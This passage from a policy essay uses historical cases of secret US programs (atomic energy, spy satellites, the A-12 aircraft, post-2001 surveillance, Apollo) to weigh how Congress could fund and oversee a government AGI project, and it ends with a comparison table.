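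Congress also gave the committee more decisions to make. The 1946 act had authorized the commission's work permanently. From 1954 the commission needed new authorization for construction projects and land purchases, and by 1963 it needed authorization for all its activities. The joint committee wrote these bills for both chambers, so the House and Senate rarely had differences to settle. Beginning in 1951, the commission also had to send the committee its plans for sharing secret atomic data with other countries and wait 30 days before acting. The same requirement later applied to some long-term contracts. Under *Chadha*, a committee could no longer block such a plan by itself, but Congress can still require the notice and the wait.

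The committee's main weakness was that its members believed in the program they oversaw. Green and Rosenthal thought the committee's defining feature was its "positive sense of mission". The committee pressed the cautious commission to expand its programs, and observers credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. It also defended the commission against the House Appropriations Committee, once keeping the Senate in session until dawn to get a budget compromise.

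Some members were uneasy about this closeness. Representative Craig Hosmer complained in 1960 that nobody was quite sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. A committee that helps make a decision has less reason to investigate it later. Symington was shocked by the influence over the committee of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program.

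In the 1970s, more people worried about reactor safety, nuclear waste and the spread of weapons. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a separate body. In 1976, Common Cause, an advocacy group, called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." Congress abolished the joint committee in a law approved in September 1977, according to the U.S. Code, and divided its responsibilities among other committees.

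Congress has not created a committee for intelligence like the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Senate rejected a similar committee for the CIA in 1956. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission suggested the atomic energy committee as a model for intelligence oversight, but the Senate left the idea out of its reforms that October.

A joint committee on AGI could solve several problems with the current system by following the project from one agency to another and hiring staff who understand the tests. But members who volunteered for it might be those most eager to win a race with China. House appropriators provided a second opinion on atomic projects because they did not share the enthusiasm of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Appropriators could do this for AGI only if they saw the same information as the joint committee.

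### Thirty years of hidden satellite money

The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs American spy satellites, is the best test of long-term secret funding. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara created it in September 1961. At first, only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew it existed, one of them later recalled. *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001) explains that Congress funded it through vaguely named lines in the defense budget.

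The few members who knew about the office asked little about it. In the 1960s, the subcommittees that oversaw intelligence typically met five times a year for a few hours, and most of their staff had no clearance. Some members preferred this arrangement. Senator Leverett Saltonstall said he would rather not have information on some subjects. Others found satellites too technical to follow, or saw no political benefit in work they could not discuss with voters.

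Laurie, writing for the office's own history program, argues that quick, informal funding helped the office build remarkable satellites. The office's deputy director recalled that almost anything technically feasible got done. This account is the best historical support for the Harrises' view that an AGI project needs steady funding with few interruptions. But the office kept the same habits after the Soviet threat ended and budgets tightened.

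In 1990 the National Reconnaissance Office bought land in Virginia for a headquarters of about 1 million square feet. Rockwell, a defense contractor, built it under its own name to hide who would use it. In the summer of 1994, Senator Dennis DeConcini, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the price was nearly double what his committee had expected. He told the Los Angeles Times that members had known about the construction but had received the costs in pieces, buried in larger accounts (*White House Kept in Dark on $310-Million Spy Office*).

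The office's leaders denied hiding anything. In 1990 they had written to the committee about the move, and Senator John Warner conceded that the costs had been in every budget since. Glickman, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, also rejected the charge in *No Intent Found to Deceive Congress on Virginia Facility* (1994). Both sides were partly right, because the office had put the money in the "base" part of its budget, which covered routine costs, so the committees had received the figures without seeing a total.

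The Senate committee quickly suspended $50 million in construction money, and the Senate capped the project at $310 million in *DeConcini (and Others) Amendment No. 2557* (Congressional Record, 1994). Congress also required any intelligence construction project above $750,000 to have its own line in the budget.

Questions about the building led to the discovery that the office had been carrying unspent money from one year to the next, and some congressional staff believed it had used part of this money for the headquarters, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). A first estimate in July 1995 put the balance at $1.7 billion, and another look at the accounts raised the figure to $3.7 billion.

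The office's own leaders had not known how much unspent money it held. Until 1992 it consisted of three programs, run by the Air Force, the CIA and the Navy, which kept separate accounts and often hid their work from one another. Senator Bob Kerrey, the committee's vice chairman, said that no money had been lost or misspent. But Congress had been approving new money each year without knowing how much the office already had. A requirement to report unspent balances would have exposed the problem without revealing anything about satellites.

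Congress recovered much of the money by giving the office less. It had already cut $1.2 billion to account for the unspent balances, and it moved another $820 million to peacekeeping in Bosnia, together about 55 percent of the $3.7 billion. Congress could likewise recover unspent no-year money from an AGI project by cutting the project's next budget, as long as the project still needed new money.

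The Senate Intelligence Committee also told the inspectors general of the CIA and the Pentagon to review the office. In February 1996 the CIA director and the defense secretary removed the office's top two managers (Los Angeles Times, 1996). According to Laurie, the office's accounting was a model for other agencies by 1999.

In November 2000, less than five years after the managers were removed, a commission proposed a new office inside the agency with deeper secrecy and exemptions from ordinary funding rules. Kerrey and Representative Porter Goss, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, led the commission. "We've got to get back to black," Kerrey said. Both lawmakers were responsible for oversight, and they now thought that openness had helped the country's enemies.

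### The aircraft that nobody outside could check

The A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy, was a special access program from the start. In January 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a contract with a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The companies were to fly the first aircraft in June 1990, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

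In December 1989, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered a review of the Pentagon's major aircraft programs as the threat from the Soviet bloc declined. The Navy and the companies assured the reviewers that the A-12 would stay below its ceiling. On April 26, 1990, Cheney announced that he would continue the A-12 but buy 620 aircraft instead of 858. On May 31, the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the companies told the Navy that they would miss the first flight date, could not meet some specifications, and would exceed the ceiling by more than they could afford.

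The Pentagon comptroller's staff had already predicted overruns in a draft document in August 1989. A review of the companies' cost reports suggested that the companies would exceed the ceiling by $1 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Navy's program manager relied on more optimistic plans instead.

Secrecy helped this optimism survive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down*, officials who worked for Cheney and the Navy secretary could not get access to the program, and secrecy prevented examinations that might have exposed the problems. Abba (2026) recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that one team of Pentagon cost analysts did not get the program's data until March 26, 1990, when the contract was more than two years old and Cheney's announcement was a month away.

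Secrecy was only part of the cause. A Navy inquiry found that the existing controls could have revealed the problems if officials had used them properly. It blamed the companies for not reporting the likely overrun and several Navy officers for poor judgment or weak supervision. Managers of an AGI project could likewise fail to act on good tests if they preferred a hopeful forecast. This would be harder if outsiders also read the test results, because they would have less to lose from bad news.

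Members of Congress began to get answers once the trouble was known. In June 1990, Representative Andy Ireland asked the Pentagon's inspector general whether Cheney had received false information. On October 4, Representative Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, asked for a review of the losses. Eight weeks later, on November 30, the inspector general's staff warned a senior Pentagon official about serious unresolved problems, without waiting for their final report. On January 4, 1991, they tentatively recommended ending the contract. The review was far quicker than the audit of Timber Wind.

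On December 31, 1990, GAO recommended that the Pentagon regularly update Congress on the A-12 program (GAO 1990). A week later the Navy terminated the contract, after Cheney decided not to "ask Congress for more money and bail the contractors out". Congress had appropriated about $6.7 billion for the A-12, and the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion of it, according to GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* (1991).

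Congress may have influenced Cheney's decision to end the program, although it did not vote to end it. To continue, he would have had to explain the overrun to members and ask them to pay for it. He faced that choice because of the price ceiling. Without one, the Navy could have kept paying the companies' rising costs from money it already had.

The Navy ended the A-12 contract for default, meaning that the companies had failed to do what they promised, and demanded $1.35 billion back. The government can do this only if the contract sets a clear standard. Officials could easily see that the A-12 had not flown by June 1990. A company training an AI model could more plausibly claim that a disappointing result was a normal part of research, so the government might have to pay a cancellation charge instead.

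### A surveillance program that renewed itself

After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some international communications without a court order if one party appeared to have links to al-Qaeda. His orders also covered other activities that stayed secret longer. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, according to the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). That amounts to more than 40 renewals before the program ended in January 2007.

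This was a much shorter deadline than any sunset discussed for an AGI project, but the person who wanted the program also decided whether to continue it. Before each renewal, intelligence officials wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. CIA lawyers checked that the draft made a compelling case for renewal and sent it back to the analysts if it didn't. A senior White House official wrote the first version of the closing paragraph, which recommended the surveillance, and no intelligence director ever refused to sign the assessment.

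The strongest challenge came from inside the executive branch. Justice Department lawyers began to doubt that some of the activities were legal, and in 2004 the department refused to approve a renewal of the program. The White House counsel certified the renewal anyway. Officials at the department and the FBI considered resigning, and the White House then agreed to change the program.

The episode shows that frequent review can help if one of the reviewers is willing to refuse. The renewal gave the lawyers a regular occasion to object, which a permanent order would not have. However, the White House could go ahead without them, so they had to threaten resignations that would damage its reputation. An AGI project's evaluators would be in a similar position if the director could overrule them, and they could not count on senior officials being ready to resign with them.

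In his orders, Bush said he would inform members of Congress when he judged it safe. The White House and the NSA's director began briefing some members on October 25, 2001. Almost two years later, Senator Rockefeller wrote the vice president a letter by hand that shows how little a member could do with such a briefing. The public learned about the program from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

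Congress ordered a full review of President Bush's warrantless surveillance program in July 2008, and five inspectors general published their unclassified findings exactly a year later. They interviewed about 200 people and read thousands of documents, but several people declined to be interviewed or did not respond, including the former CIA director, the former attorney general and the author of early legal opinions on the program. The inspectors general concluded that the program had received too little legal review at the start and that its effectiveness was unclear, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in the Office of Nancy Pelosi's *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009).

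By then the program had been over for more than two years. The Justice Department's inspector general released part of the classified report only after the newspaper sued. Like the Timber Wind audit, the review came too late to help Congress oversee the program itself, though it could still help with later ones.

### What Apollo did in the open

President Eisenhower at first wanted to put the whole American space program in the Pentagon, but Vice President Richard Nixon and science adviser James Killian persuaded him to split it. Congress created NASA in 1958 as a public civilian agency, and the spy satellites stayed secret. Members therefore voted each year on public budgets for the Apollo moon program while most of them did not know that the National Reconnaissance Office existed.

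Apollo's openness made oversight much easier. Any member of Congress could question its cost, engineers outside the government could comment on its plans, and everyone could see whether astronauts had reached the moon. The United States still beat the Soviet Union to a crewed landing, so funding a program openly does not necessarily mean losing a race.

An AGI project could also separate public work from secret work, as the US did in space. Its budget, buildings and safety research could be largely public, while the weights and the methods used to produce them stayed secret. The separation would be harder to maintain than it was for space, because safety researchers need to work with the secret model, whereas NASA's engineers did not need spy satellites to reach the moon.

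### Where the comparison fails

The government was the only customer for the Manhattan Project, and it could stop the work by ending the funding. AI companies already have the researchers, the data centers and the models. Statecraft's inflation adjustment would put the Manhattan Project's $2 billion at about $30 billion today, less than a twentieth of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. If Congress refused to fund an AGI project, the companies' researchers might keep building AGI with private money.

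AI companies also give Congress a source of information that it lacked in 1944, when the Manhattan Project had no commercial counterpart. Today a member who doubted a classified briefing could ask outside experts what the best commercial models can do. This comparison would become less useful if the project absorbed the leading companies or moved far ahead of them.

Software is also much easier to copy than anything the earlier programs produced. A spy who stole the design of the atomic bomb still needed enormous factories to produce uranium or plutonium, while someone who stole an AI model would need only enough chips to run it. Project leaders therefore have a better reason to limit access than the satellite office had for hiding the price of its headquarters. But copying also makes late oversight riskier. When Congress cancels an aircraft, it can verify that the aircraft is no longer flown,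 but a copied model could stay in use after the project closed.

The number of people working on a secret program also affects whether Congress learns of it. Members of Congress heard about the Manhattan Project because its 120,000 workers talked to their neighbors. An AGI project might employ only a few thousand people, many of them already used to keeping commercial secrets. Its large data centers would attract attention, but they could be mistaken for a cloud company's, much as the satellite office's headquarters appeared to belong to Rockwell.

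These cases are also unrepresentative. Historians know about several of them because of scandals, and programs that Congress supervised quietly have left fewer records. Most of the disputes were about waste, delay or legality, so they offer little evidence of whether members would recognize a dangerous test result in time to act. The closest example is reactor safety, which the joint committee was slow to take up even though it had better information than any other committee.

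### The programs and proposals side by side

The last two rows of the table add the U.S.-China Commission's recommendation and Hastings-Woodhouse's design, which is the most detailed on safety and inspection. Neither would give any committee the right to full information that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. Members would still be better able to oversee a secret project than in 1944, because Congress has since created inspectors general and notice rules.

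| Program or proposal | Who authorized it | How Congress funded it | Who in Congress knew | Who checked it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The president | Broad army accounts | Leaders and some appropriators, in general terms | War Department; Truman's committee turned away | The president, or a cut to the wider accounts |
| Atomic energy, 1946–1977 | Congress | Appropriations, with yearly authorization of all activities from 1963 | The joint committee, in detail | The joint committee and appropriators | A new law or a refusal of funds |
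| National Reconnaissance Office | The defense secretary | Vague lines in the defense budget | A few appropriators at first, later the intelligence committees | Intelligence committees, then inspectors general | An executive decision or a refusal of funds |
| A-12 aircraft | The Pentagon | About $6.7 billion for a special access program | Members knew of the aircraft, but not the overrun until mid-1990 | Navy inquiry, inspector general and GAO, all in 1990 | Default by the companies, or a refusal of funds |
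| Surveillance after 2001 | The president, about every 45 days | Classified intelligence budgets | Members the White House chose to brief | Justice Department lawyers, then five inspectors general | The president, or a new law |
| Apollo | The president and Congress | Public yearly appropriations | Everyone | Ordinary committees and GAO | A refusal of the next year's funds |
| Commission's 2024 recommendation | Congress would | Multiyear contracts, no amount | No reports required | Nobody named | No end date; Congress could refuse funds |
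| Hastings-Woodhouse's design | Congress for the board, perhaps the president for the project | Not specified | Readers of the inspector general's reports, twice a year | The board, internal auditors and inspectors general | The board or president could pause it; Congress could refuse funds |
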